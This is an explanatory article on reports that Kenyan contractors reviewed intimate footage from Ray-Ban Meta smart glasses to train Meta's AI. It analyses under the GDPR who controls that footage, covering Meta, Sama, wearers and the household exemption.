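# Meta's smart glasses footage in Kenya and European data protection law

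## What the Swedish newspapers reported and which legal terms matter

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a built-in camera, microphones and a voice assistant. The American technology company Meta develops them with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica. On 27 February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that contract workers in Nairobi, Kenya, were watching footage from the glasses to train Meta's artificial intelligence, and that some of it showed people undressing, using the toilet or having sex. Meta also sells the glasses in the European Union, whose main law on the use of personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits what a company may do with a recording of a person. The reports therefore raised the legal questions of whether Meta may collect such footage, show it to contractors and send it to Kenya, and what it owes the people filmed.

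The glasses could record many people. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. The wearer starts the camera with a button or a spoken command, and can ask the assistant about whatever is in view. A small light on the frame shows people nearby that the camera is running, but neither they nor the wearer can tell from it that a stranger may later watch the recording.

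Strangers watch the footage because AI models of this kind learn from labelled examples. Annotators, who label images, video or text, mark what is in each clip, and the model learns from thousands of these labels to tell a kitchen from a bedroom. Meta had outsourced some of this work to Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. Sama began in 2008 as a social enterprise that offered digital work to people in low-income communities, and it has also worked for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

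### What the workers described

The reporters interviewed more than 30 Sama employees (PiunikaWeb, 2026) and current and former Meta employees. The Sama employees all spoke anonymously because they feared dismissal. Sama also bound its staff with strict confidentiality agreements (TechCabal, *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*).

The annotators said they saw most kinds of domestic life. Some clips showed ordinary rooms. Others showed people on the toilet or undressing, wearers watching pornography, and wearers who had recorded themselves having sex. Bank cards were legible in some of the footage. One worker said of the people in the bathroom clips, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." That is a reasonable guess for the bathroom clips, but it fits the sex recordings less well because wearers may have made some of those on purpose. In those cases,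 it is unclear whether the other person knew about the recording, or whether either of them expected people in Nairobi to watch it.

In the account that later coverage repeated most often, a contractor described a clip in which a man took off his glasses and put them on a bedside table with the camera still running. His wife then came in and undressed, apparently without knowing that the glasses were filming. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, called this a "documented case", which is too strong because the only public evidence is one worker's recollection of one clip. The account is still a useful example for the legal questions because the wife is a bystander, someone other than the wearer whom the glasses record. She had not asked the assistant anything, and she was in her own bedroom.

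Annotators told the newspapers that they also worked on text, checking whether the assistant had answered wearers' questions correctly, which meant reading the questions. This work got much less attention than the nudity, but any legal assessment should cover it, because what people ask an assistant can be as private as what the camera records.

The Next Web adds that annotators had no way to contact the people in the clips, had no channel for flagging footage that seemed to lack consent, and could not refuse a task without risking their jobs. If that is right, an annotator who saw that a clip had plainly been recorded by accident could do nothing but label it.

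Accounts differ on how well Meta disguised the people in the footage. The Next Web wrote that nobody anonymised it before review and that workers could see faces. Meta says that it blurs faces. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that, according to the newspapers' own sources, the safeguards exist but sometimes fail. That account deserves more trust than The Next Web's because the sources described the system from the inside and had no obvious reason to credit Meta with a safeguard it lacked. Even so, blurring a face does not make a clip anonymous if the bank card on the table is readable or the voice is recognisable.

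### What Meta said

In its first reply, which the newspapers printed with their investigation, Meta said that humans may review people's interactions with its AI. As Kanchwala (2026) observed, the reply did not directly address how footage of this kind had reached annotators.

After publication, a Meta spokesperson gave a fuller statement, which Gioino quotes. The spokesperson said that when people share content with Meta AI, "we sometimes use contractors to review this data" to improve the glasses, as Meta's privacy policy states, and that the company first filters the data to protect people's privacy. Meta told the BBC that the filtering includes, for example, blurring faces.

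Meta confirms that human review takes place, meaning that people working for Meta or its contractors view users' recordings or AI conversations. In the statement as quoted, Meta does not deny that annotators saw people naked or having sex. Its defence is that its policy discloses the practice and that the material is filtered before review.

The words "filtered" and "share" in that defence are both ambiguous. "Filtered" could mean that software removes nearly all intimate clips before anyone sees them, or that it blurs some faces and passes everything else along. The workers' accounts are hard to reconcile with the first reading. "Share" would ordinarily mean a deliberate act, such as sending a photograph to a friend. But the assistant needs an image to answer a question about one, and the reporters' test of the glasses indicated that many AI functions depend on a connection to remote servers.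 A wearer who asks the assistant to identify a plant may therefore have "shared" the picture without thinking of it that way.

Some coverage has described the arrangement as more voluntary than the newspapers' investigation found it to be. Gioino wrote that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, and The Next Web describes Meta's policy the same way. Whether the sharing was voluntary matters legally because a company that relies on people's consent has to show that they had a real choice.

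Meta's promotion of the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" has led to a lawsuit in the United States. On 4 March two buyers, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, brought a class action against Meta and Luxottica of America, accusing them of failing to disclose that footage went to a subcontractor in Kenya for manual labelling. The case rests on American federal and state law, so it will not decide anything under the GDPR.

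Meta's position does not seem to have changed much since. In July 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported new measures against covert recording, but the account of human review was still that contractors may look at media people share with Meta AI, after filtering.

### The end of the Sama contract

By then Meta had ended its contract with Sama. Meta says it first suspended the work during its own inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama tried to keep the work and failed. On 16 April, seven weeks after the investigation appeared, Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi under Kenya's Employment Act. They had six days' warning, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged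 Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). The BBC brought the dispute to a wider audience on 30 April.

Meta told the BBC that it ended its contract with Sama because "they don't meet our standards", but declined to say which standards or when it had made the assessment. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any shortfall beforehand. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, which represents data workers, alleged that Meta was retaliating against people who had talked, and that the standards were "standards of secrecy". The Next Web reports that Meta has not responded to that allegation.

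The timing makes it hard to believe that the investigation had nothing to do with Meta's decision to drop Sama, but it does not show how the two are connected. A company might drop a supplier to punish a leak, because a review found that the supplier handled sensitive footage badly, or because the supplier had become an embarrassment. Meta could narrow this down by naming the standard that Sama failed to meet. Until it does, its explanation is no better supported than Wambalo's.

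Headlines that Meta or Sama fired the workers who spoke up overstate the facts. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of the 1,108 had jobs tied to the Meta work. Only thirty-odd people were interviewed, so the great majority of the 1,108 cannot have been among them. The interviewees were also anonymous, so the layoffs don't show which of them lost a job. Many people who had not talked to a reporter lost their work soon after a few colleagues did talk to one, and other annotators will have noticed.

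Why Meta ended its contract with Sama matters little under European data protection law. If Meta used footage unlawfully in 2025, ending the contract in 2026 does not make that use lawful. Meta also did not announce an end to human review when it dropped Sama.

*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama's legal troubles began before the glasses. It moderated Facebook content in Nairobi between 2019 and 2023, and former moderators sued both Sama and Meta, alleging conditions that amounted to human trafficking and interference with attempts to form a union. The liquidation could make the facts about the glasses harder to establish, because Sama may not keep its instructions to annotators and its task logs for long. If they survive, they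 are among the few records that could confirm or correct what the workers said.

### How strong the evidence is

The investigation rests on testimony. The newspapers published no clips from the glasses and no internal documents from Meta or Sama. The missing clips should not count against them, because printing an image of a woman undressing in her bedroom would have repeated the intrusion they were reporting. The lack of documents is a greater loss, because the interviews cannot establish how often annotators were shown such intimate footage. Labelling instructions, or a record of how many clips annotators rejected as too intimate, would have shown this.

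It is good testimony, though. Several people with direct access described the same kinds of scene, at some risk to their livelihoods. They also mentioned the blurring, which counts in Meta's favour and which people inventing a scandal would probably have left out. Meta has confirmed that contractors look at what the glasses record, the part of the story that outsiders would have found hardest to check.

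Later coverage adds very little support for these claims. Dozens of outlets have described the bathroom clips and the bedside table, but they took these details from the same interviews.

The most important gap for European law is that nothing in the scenes the workers described shows where they were filmed. TechCabal wrote cautiously that the investigation "raises questions" about how data from Europe or the United States come to be processed in Kenya. It is documented that contractors review footage from Meta's glasses. The allegation that annotators in Nairobi saw intimate footage has strong support, and Meta has not denied it in the statements quoted here. Some of this footage plausibly came from European users, since Meta sells the glasses in Europe, but the workers' accounts do not prove it.

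### Five terms from the GDPR

Applying European law to these facts takes a small vocabulary.

*Personal data* are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including a recognisable image or voice. The GDPR's basic rules protect both the person wearing the glasses and the people filmed, whoever owns the camera, so the wife in the bedroom has rights over the footage of her even if she has never had an account with Meta. Brian Hall, an American privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, complained that "our privacy laws" protect the wearers and neglect the people in front of them. Nearly anything a company does with personal data counts as *processing*, from recording and storing a clip to watching, labelling or deleting it.

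The *controller* is whoever decides why and how personal data are used, and it has the main duties under the law. TechCabal notes that Meta's Irish subsidiary has taken on responsibility for complying with the GDPR for European users.

A *processor* is a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. A contractor that labels clips to a client's specification would normally be one. A controller keeps its legal duties when it hires a processor, so blaming the contractor is a weak defence.

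The GDPR requires every use of personal data to have at least one *legal basis*. Article 6 lists six, including consent and the need to perform a contract with the person concerned. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose separately, so Meta may well have one for using an image to answer the wearer's question and still lack one for keeping the image to train a model.

A *supervisory authority* is the independent public regulator that enforces the GDPR in an EU country. It can investigate a company, order it to stop using data, and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European establishment takes the lead. For Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, even when a complaint starts with a Swedish newspaper report.

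## What the glasses send to Meta and which footage people review

A photo that someone takes with the button on Ray-Ban Meta glasses can stay on their phone without ever being sent to Meta. When they ask the assistant about something in view, the glasses send Meta a picture, because the assistant runs on Meta's servers and needs the picture to answer. Much of the coverage of the Swedish investigation did not distinguish between these two uses. An assessor has to, because Meta can only misuse pictures it receives.

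### From the camera to the annotator's screen

The wearer starts a recording with the button or by speaking. Meta's privacy policy for the glasses in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) took effect on 5 March 2026 (Meta, 2026). Under this policy, photos and videos stay on the glasses until they move to the Meta AI app on the wearer's phone. Meta collects them if the wearer turns on "cloud processing" in the app, asks the assistant about something in view, submits a picture or video to the assistant, or uploads one to Facebook or Instagram.

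Asking the assistant is the easiest of these to do without thinking. When Meta introduced camera questions in early 2024, the wearer had to begin with "Hey Meta, look and tell me", according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. Late that year Meta changed the assistant to infer from the question whether it needs a picture, so the wearer could just ask, "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" The glasses then take a photo and send it to Meta. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* explains that Meta keeps the photo but it does not appear in the wearer's camera roll, so a wearer looking there would not see if it had caught somebody getting changed in the background.

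The next step is the automated filter, which the annotators allege is unreliable. In its quoted statements, Meta describes the filter as a way to hide identifying information, such as faces and number plates, and does not mention nudity. Such a filter would still let through images of naked people, even if it blurred every face.

How Meta selects material for human review is unknown. UploadVR reports that contractors rate whether a portion of the assistant's answers were useful or accurate, but gives no figure. Meta explains in its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) that reviewers are particularly helpful with voice interactions that machines are likely to misinterpret. If Meta picks pictures in a similar way, accidental and confusing captures would make up a larger share of the pictures reviewed than of all pictures taken. That is a guess, but it would help to explain why annotators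 saw scenes that few people would show an assistant on purpose.

Viewing by contractors, the last step, is documented, but the only evidence that workers in Nairobi saw footage of naked people is their own accounts. UploadVR reports that their office did not let staff bring in recording devices. This lowers the risk of a leak, but it may also be why no clip has emerged to confirm their accounts.

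### What the wearer can switch off

| Use of the glasses | What Meta receives | What the wearer can switch off | How long Meta keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a photo or video on the phone | No picture, unless cloud storage is on | Cloud storage | 30 days, if cloud storage is on |
| Asking the assistant about something in view | A photo, the spoken question and a transcript | Storage of the voice recording, or the whole assistant | Photo: no period in the glasses policy. Stored voice recordings and transcripts: up to a year |
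| Holding a live AI session | Images and sound while the session runs | The session, by pausing or ending it | No period on Meta's help page; the wearer can delete transcripts |
| Sharing "Additional Data" | Statistics about how the wearer uses the device | All of it | As long as Meta decides it needs the data |

Cloud storage is optional, but some features need it, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice command. Meta told Engadget that it does not train AI on the content of users' photos and videos, whether or not cloud storage is on. *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a guide for sales staff at EssilorLuxottica's retail chain Sunglass Hut, is less definite. It repeats that Meta does not use pictures in the phone's gallery to develop AI, but adds that once a wearer shares them with a product such as a cloud service, that product's policies apply.

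Wearers can't ask the assistant about what the camera sees and also opt out of human review of the pictures. UploadVR contrasts this with Apple, which made human review of Siri recordings opt-in after a scandal in 2019, and with Google, which lets users of its Gemini assistant opt out. European wearers can still refuse storage of their voice recordings and keep using the assistant, a choice Americans have lost. Refusing doesn't affect photos, which still go to Meta.

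The retention periods for voice recordings come from Meta's general notice of July 2025, which Meta did not write specifically for Europe. When Meta's systems detect that the assistant was activated by mistake, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detection. If the systems miss the mistake, Meta can keep the recording for up to a year, like any other. Meta also promises in the notice that deleting a recording deletes "the data associated with that interaction", but does not specify whether that includes a photo the glasses took at the same moment.

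Live AI lets the wearer hold a running conversation with the assistant about their surroundings. The camera and microphone stay on throughout, according to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, and the wearer does not have to repeat "Hey Meta" after starting. In mid-2026 Meta offered live AI only in the United States and Canada.

The last row of the table has caused the most confusion. During setup, the app asks whether the wearer wants to share Additional Data to improve Meta's products. Meta's example of such data is usage analytics, and its policy covers photos and videos separately. Refusing to share Additional Data therefore stops Meta from collecting some statistics but does not affect the pictures that accompany questions to the assistant. This may be why Gioino and The Next Web described the footage as coming from people who had opted in, although the opt-in seems to cover different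 data.

The glasses send Meta some information regardless of what the wearer chooses. Meta automatically collects what it calls Essential Data, such as whether Bluetooth is working, and receives a log when the glasses crash. In a disclosure under the EU's Data Act, a law on access to data from connected products, Meta (2025) states that it continually collects data on the glasses' performance, use and environment while they are connected to the app. It decides case by case how long to keep this data.

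### Changes to the terms since February 2026

The European policy of 5 March took effect six days after the Swedish report. Companies usually prepare such updates well ahead, so the policy was probably not a response to the report.

The policy lists Additional Data, bug reports and some location data under the heading of improving Meta's products, and a later part adds voice recordings that wearers choose to store. Pictures from camera questions appear only under the heading of providing the service. This does not rule out other uses of those pictures, because the policy supplements Meta's general privacy policy and incorporates the purposes listed there.

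Meta has since been more explicit in Britain, which left the EU but kept a similar data protection law. In the British version of the policy, in force since 12 October 2026, Meta (2026) states that it may use photos and videos from interactions with the assistant to improve its products, "including AI at Meta", and that it will use the text transcripts this way. Wearers can decide whether Meta stores their voice recordings, but the policy offers no such choice for the photos, videos or transcripts. Under the European version from March, live captions and translation are processed on the glasses and in the app, whereas under the British version they may also be processed on Meta's servers.

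The British terms do not apply to a wearer in Sweden. But because Meta sells the same glasses in both places, they make it harder to read the omission in the European terms as a promise.

Sunglass Hut's guidance also tells staff that Meta has used people's interactions with Meta AI in the EU to improve the assistant since "May 27th, 2026". The year is probably a mistake for 2025, because Meta had earlier announced that it would start training AI on European users' data on 27 May 2025. In that case, Meta was using Europeans' interactions to improve the assistant nine months before the Swedish report. If 2026 is correct, Meta started three months after the report, and it is harder to explain how a European picture could have been in the training work that the annotators described.

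### The reporters' test in Sweden

Besides consulting Meta's terms, the Swedish reporters bought a pair of the glasses in Gothenburg, set them up and refused to share extra data. The assistant was unusable without an internet connection. They examined the network traffic and found that the phone was in contact with Meta servers in Luleå, in northern Sweden, and in Denmark. Meta has large data centres in both countries.

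The test confirms that even when the wearer refuses Additional Data, Meta processes their question on its own servers rather than on the phone. At least some of those servers are in the EU.

Monitoring a phone's traffic cannot show that anything went to Kenya, because it reveals only the first place the data go. If Meta later copies a picture to another country, or lets a contractor abroad open it on a screen, that happens on Meta's side, where the reporters could not see it. For the same reason, the absence of a Kenyan address from the traffic is no evidence that the pictures stayed in Scandinavia. Apps also normally encrypt what they send, so this kind of test reveals where the data go much more readily than what they contain.

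The reporters also visited ten retailers to find out what staff tell customers about data. Some staff said that the data stayed with the wearer. That is true of photos in the gallery, but the assistant sends pictures to Meta when people ask it questions. Sunglass Hut's guidance mentions that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, but it also advises staff to acknowledge a customer's concern and then shift the focus to the privacy of photos and the recording light. A customer who hears mostly about those two things will learn little about what the assistant sends to Meta.

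### Whether wearers can tell when they are sharing

Meta's defence that reviewers see only what people share with Meta AI depends on wearers knowing when they are sharing, and its critics say they often do not. Engadget's writer, who has covered the glasses since 2021, observed that Meta does not make the role of contractors clear when someone uses an AI feature. UploadVR is concerned about accidental activation, because the glasses sometimes mishear ordinary speech as "Hey Meta". Since the change in late 2024, a misheard sentence is much more likely to make them take a picture.

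Meta's own terms support the critics on this point. Its European policy defines voice interactions to include any background sound and interactions that begin by mistake. What Meta calls "sharing" can therefore include a recording that the wearer did not know about. Most people would not call an accidental recording sharing, so both sides could be right about where the data go and still disagree.

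Some of the workers' accounts are hard to reconcile with Meta's position, even by its own definition. Annotators described videos in which wearers had recorded themselves having sex. If a couple recorded such a video with the button and kept it on a phone, no annotator should have seen it. The assistant may have activated by mistake, the wearer may have had a live AI session running, or Meta's description of how footage reaches annotators may be incomplete.

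Nobody has published evidence showing which feature produced any of the clips. A live session could explain the clip of the man who put his glasses on the bedside table, because the camera would have kept running until he ended the session. Meta could clear up much of this by listing the features whose recordings human reviewers can see.

### Whether footage from European users reached Nairobi

No public evidence places any of the clips in the EU. What remains is circumstantial, and it points in both directions.

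European wearers could have sent pictures through camera questions for about ten months before the Swedish report. In an announcement first published in November 2024, Meta (2024) limited camera questions to the United States, Canada and Australia. An update of 23 April 2025 brought the voice assistant to Sweden and promised camera questions in all supported EU countries from the following week. Meta's statements about contractors make no exception for European wearers. Language would not have been much of an obstacle either. The announcement named English, French, Italian and Spanish, so a Swede probably had to ask in English, which annotators in Nairobi can read.

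Americans and Canadians could ask camera questions for more than a year before Europeans could, so they had much longer to contribute pictures. They were also the only wearers with live AI. If the videos came from live sessions, they most likely came from North America, and the bedside table scene that alarmed Europeans may well be American. European material is more likely to be still photos from ordinary camera questions. Meta might also have sent European pictures to reviewers elsewhere, though its glasses policy doesn't commit Meta to doing so.

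It is plausible, then, that annotators in Nairobi saw still images from the EU, but this is unproven, and it would be wrong for a complaint to treat it as established. Meta and Sama have the records that could settle the question. Some may surface first in the American class action, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. Fortune (2026) reported that the plaintiffs widened that case on 31 August 2026 to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but appeared in recordings.

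Meta's contract with Sama has ended, so this is mainly a question about past footage. However, Meta told Engadget in August 2026 that it sometimes uses contractors for human review.

### An example from Gothenburg

The origin of the real clips is uncertain, so a made-up case is more useful for testing the law. Suppose a wearer at home in Gothenburg notices an old radio on a shelf and asks, "Hey Meta, what is this?" An overnight guest is undressing at the other end of the room, in view of the camera. The wearer is not thinking about the guest, who has no Meta account and does not know that the glasses have taken a picture. During setup, the wearer refused Additional Data and the storage of voice recordings.

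The glasses photograph the radio and the guest. The app sends the photo to Meta, perhaps to Luleå, and the assistant answers with the make of the radio. Neither refusal prevents this. The photo does not appear in the wearer's camera roll, so the wearer has no particular reason to learn that the guest is in it.

Suppose Meta then selects the photo for review, the filter blurs the guest's face but not the body, and an annotator in Nairobi opens it to check whether the assistant named the radio correctly. Meta or the annotators have described something like each of these later steps, but nobody has shown that all of them happened to one picture from Europe.

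## Who is legally responsible for the footage

Several parties are involved in the imagined photo of the radio and the guest. The wearer asked the question, Meta's Irish subsidiary is responsible for the service in Europe, its American parent develops the AI, EssilorLuxottica makes the frames, and a contractor such as Sama employs the annotator. Under the GDPR, Meta becomes the controller of the photo no later than when its servers receive it. The wearer is probably exempt from the GDPR, and the contractor is probably a processor.

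### How the GDPR assigns responsibility

Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever actually decides the "purposes and means" of the processing. A contract that calls a company a processor is evidence of its role, but it isn't conclusive if the company acts differently in practice. Parties that make these decisions together are joint controllers, and a person in the footage can exercise their rights against any of them.

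An assessor has to ask who decides at each step, because a party can be responsible for one use of a picture but not the next. The EU Court of Justice took this approach in *Fashion ID* (2019). An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

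A company can be a joint controller of data it never sees. According to Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), the Court held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) that organisations running Facebook fan pages can share responsibility for data protection failings there. The organisation in that case received only anonymous statistics about its visitors. A company involved with the glasses therefore can't avoid responsibility just by showing that it never received any footage.

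### When the wearer is exempt

The GDPR does not apply to a private person's "purely personal or household activity". Three judgments of the Court of Justice mark the limits of this household exemption. All three interpret the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept the exemption's wording.

Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, set up web pages at home in 1998 with information for parishioners, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003). She described 18 colleagues in mildly humorous terms, gave some of their telephone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor. She had no commercial motive, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* that the household exemption covers only activities in the course of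 private or family life, which do not include publishing data on the internet for an indefinite number of people.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after years of attacks on his family and home. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped to identify two suspects, one of whom questioned whether the camera was lawful. In the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, the Court read the exemption for personal activity narrowly, partly because the activity must be "purely" personal. Ryneš fell outside it because the camera also watched a public space, even though he had published nothing. The Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014) shows that the law still allowed for his interest in protecting his family and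 property, so falling outside the exemption did not make the camera illegal.

Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers in a Latvian police station while he was giving a statement, and put the video on YouTube. In 2019 the Court held that the exemption did not cover him, because he had let anyone watch the video. The Court left open whether he could rely on the separate rules for journalism.

In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common positions, applied these cases to wearers in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Under the statement, a wearer who shares a clip only with a friend or relative is exempt from the GDPR. A wearer who posts it publicly on social media, or who uses the glasses in professional, official or political activities, is a controller or joint controller and must comply with the whole GDPR, including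 the duty to inform the people filmed. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had already made a similar distinction for other wearable cameras in its *Guidance on Body Worn Cameras or Action Cameras* (2023).

When someone wears the glasses at work, the controller is usually the employer. In *Smart Classes im Krankenhaus*, the data protection authority of the German state of Thuringia (TLfDI) considers a hospital doctor who wears them. It treats the hospital as the controller if the hospital employs the doctor, and Meta as the hospital's processor. But it suspects that the hospital could not restrict Meta's use of the data enough, because the glasses are so closely tied to Meta's online services. If Meta used the hospital's pictures for its own purposes, it would be a controller for that use.

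Lawyers disagree most about a wearer who films strangers in the street and keeps the recording private. In CNPD's *Smart glasses*, Luxembourg's authority takes the strict view that filming passers-by is likely to bring the wearer under the GDPR. The Swedish authority is more relaxed. IMY's *Smart glasses* compares the glasses to a phone camera and mentions the GDPR only for businesses and for people who share a video widely. IMY's *Vägledning om streaming av barn- och ungdomsidrott*, its guidance on streaming children's sport, also treats spectators who film a youth match for their own use as exempt.

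The law firm Noerr defends the relaxed view in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. It argues that *Ryneš* concerned a fixed camera that continuously recorded one place, and that the exemption depends on the purpose of a recording, regardless of where someone makes it. This is persuasive for a holiday photo, but less so for a wearer who records a whole commute, because that recording captures everyone who passes, much as Ryneš's did.

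The Hamburg data protection authority goes furthest, concluding that a wearer loses the exemption whenever Meta may train AI on their interactions, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026). Meta does this unless the wearer objects. The data then leave the wearer's private sphere for Meta's own purpose. The authority considers the wearer and Meta joint controllers of the training data about other people, and each needs a legal basis.

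The first half of that argument has some force, since a picture in a training set is no longer a household matter. The second half is hard to reconcile with *Fashion ID*, although the Hamburg authority relies on that case. Someone who asks about a radio does not decide to train a model, just as the clothing shop in that case did not decide what Facebook did with its visitors' data. Hamburg's view would also require many private people to find a legal basis for training that they neither run nor directly benefit from. The EDPB's examples of what ends the household exemption do not include AI training.

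Wearers who are exempt from the GDPR still have to obey other laws. IMY warns that secretly filming someone inside a home, a toilet or a changing room without their consent can be a crime in Sweden.

### Why the exemption does not cover Meta

The exemption is for natural persons, meaning human beings, so a company can't use it. Recital 18 of the GDPR, part of the introductory text that guides how courts read the articles, confirms that the regulation applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. This answers the argument Meta might make that it merely supplies a tool for other people's private activities.

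The EDPB repeats the point in paragraph 16 of its statement and names the makers of smart glasses and the providers of linked apps and AI systems. Whether such a company is a controller depends on whether it decides the purposes and means of the processing. The EDPB's main example, in paragraph 17, is almost identical to the Gothenburg case. An AI provider answers the wearer's question by analysing an image from the glasses' camera, and other people appear in the image.

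The EDPB adds that these controllers should not rely on wearers to meet the companies' duties, such as informing other people who are recorded (paragraph 18). It also says that any new use of the data brings further duties (paragraph 19). Europrivacy (2026), which republished the EDPB's press release, says the new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the company first collected the data.

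*EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the EDPB named no manufacturer and that its statement binds no particular company. Meta could therefore dispute the EDPB's reading in court, but it would have difficulty doing so for the assistant, because Meta designed the assistant, decides when it needs a picture, and runs the servers that analyse the picture.

### The retailers' view that the wearer is responsible

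The optical retailers Synsam and Synoptik say the wearer is responsible. This position has some merit, because the wearer decides where to look and when to speak, and only the wearer can warn a guest. Several authorities also direct their advice mainly at wearers. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* observes that the Norwegian and French authorities largely leave it to citizens to behave decently. The Polish authority, UODO, writes in *Inteligentne okulary* (2026) that users are responsible for what they collect and spread, but only once they go beyond personal use.

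All of this supports the claim that wearers have duties, but not that Meta has none. The GDPR allows several controllers for the same picture, and even the Hamburg authority, which is strict with wearers, holds Meta responsible too.

A wearer at home is usually exempt from the GDPR. If the wearer alone were responsible, as the retailers maintain, nobody would be responsible under the GDPR for a picture of a guest, even after Meta had copied it to a server and shown it to a contractor. Recital 18 rules out that result. The wearer could also do little to meet that responsibility, because they have no say in how the filter works, which pictures Meta selects for review, or who looks at them.

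Europrivacy reports that on 2 October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million over its use of data about people on the dating app Grindr. Xandr had relied on invalid consent that Grindr collected. The authority held that each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own use of the data. A company that relied on private wearers of smart glasses to ask their guests for consent would have a weaker excuse than Xandr, which relied on another company with its own legal duties.

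A shop that sells the glasses is not a controller of the footage, because it does not decide what Meta does with it. The shop may still have duties under other laws. In August 2026 the German organisation HateAid (2026) filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retail chains, arguing that selling the glasses is an offence under a German telecommunications and data protection act. That complaint concerns the product and does not depend on who controls the footage.

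### Meta's companies and EssilorLuxottica

European users would naturally start with Meta's Irish subsidiary, but Meta has more than one. HateAid's complaint is directed at the management of Meta Platforms Technologies Ireland Limited, while PPC Land reports that the Hamburg authority is investigating the glasses of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. Anyone writing to Meta about a picture can check which company the current privacy policy names as controller.

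The role of the American parent, Meta Platforms, Inc., is less clear. If it only stores or analyses European pictures on the Irish company's instructions, it is a processor. If its managers decide to train the next model on pictures from camera questions, or choose which of those pictures people will review, it is a controller for those purposes, probably jointly with the Irish company. Joint control is plausible because large technology companies often make such decisions at headquarters. Internal records of who approved the review programme would show whether control is in fact joint.

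EssilorLuxottica's part in the footage seems to be small. Designing and selling a frame with a camera does not make a company the controller of every picture the camera takes, and in Meta's account of the data path, the pictures go to Meta. EssilorLuxottica would become a joint controller if it helped to decide how to use the pictures, even if it never received any, under *Wirtschaftsakademie*. Neither company has clarified whether it does. In the article *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*, EssilorLuxottica said only that it works with the authorities to "safeguard privacy", and Meta's spokesperson referred to that statement.

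### When Sama was a processor and when it would be a controller

The workers' accounts suggest that Sama was a processor, as a labelling contractor normally is. Meta needed the labels, and the annotators worked through the tasks they received. A processor can make practical decisions, such as which employees do the work, how to organise shifts or what software to use, without becoming a controller. Only the controller can decide what the data are for, and it normally also decides which data to use and how long to keep them.

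Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that starts to decide the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. Sama would have become a controller if it had kept clips to train its own model or to build a dataset for another client. Nobody has published evidence that it did. Its annotators handled the footage as Sama's staff, so they were not separate processors. An annotator who took a copy of a clip home for private reasons would be acting outside that role and could be personally responsible.

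Sama's legal role also depends on which Meta company signed its contract. If the American parent hired Sama while acting as a processor for the Irish company, Sama was a sub-processor. The Irish company, as controller, would still be responsible for the whole chain, including the contract terms and the oversight of the work in Nairobi.

### Who is responsible for the Gothenburg picture

The wearer in Gothenburg was at home, asked about a radio for private reasons, and published nothing, so the household exemption very probably applies under the EDPB's approach. The Hamburg authority would disagree unless the wearer had objected to AI training. Refusing Additional Data and the storage of voice recordings does not appear to count as that objection.

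Meta is arguably a controller of the capture itself, because the wearer only asked a question and Meta's software triggered the photo to answer it. The case for treating Meta as a controller is much stronger once its servers receive the picture.

| Step | Responsible party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer asks about the radio and the glasses take a photo | The wearer, but probably exempt; arguably Meta too | The wearer acts privately at home; Meta designed the assistant to decide when to take a photo |
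| Meta receives the photo and answers | Meta's Irish company, as controller | It provides the AI service and decides how to analyse the image |
| Meta keeps the photo and selects it for review or training | Meta's Irish company, perhaps jointly with the American parent | These purposes are Meta's own; the parent shares control if it helps to set them |
| An annotator in Nairobi opens the photo | Meta remains the controller; Sama is a processor | Sama labels the photo on Meta's instructions |
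| Sama keeps a copy for its own use (hypothetical) | Sama, as controller | Sama would be deciding the purpose itself |

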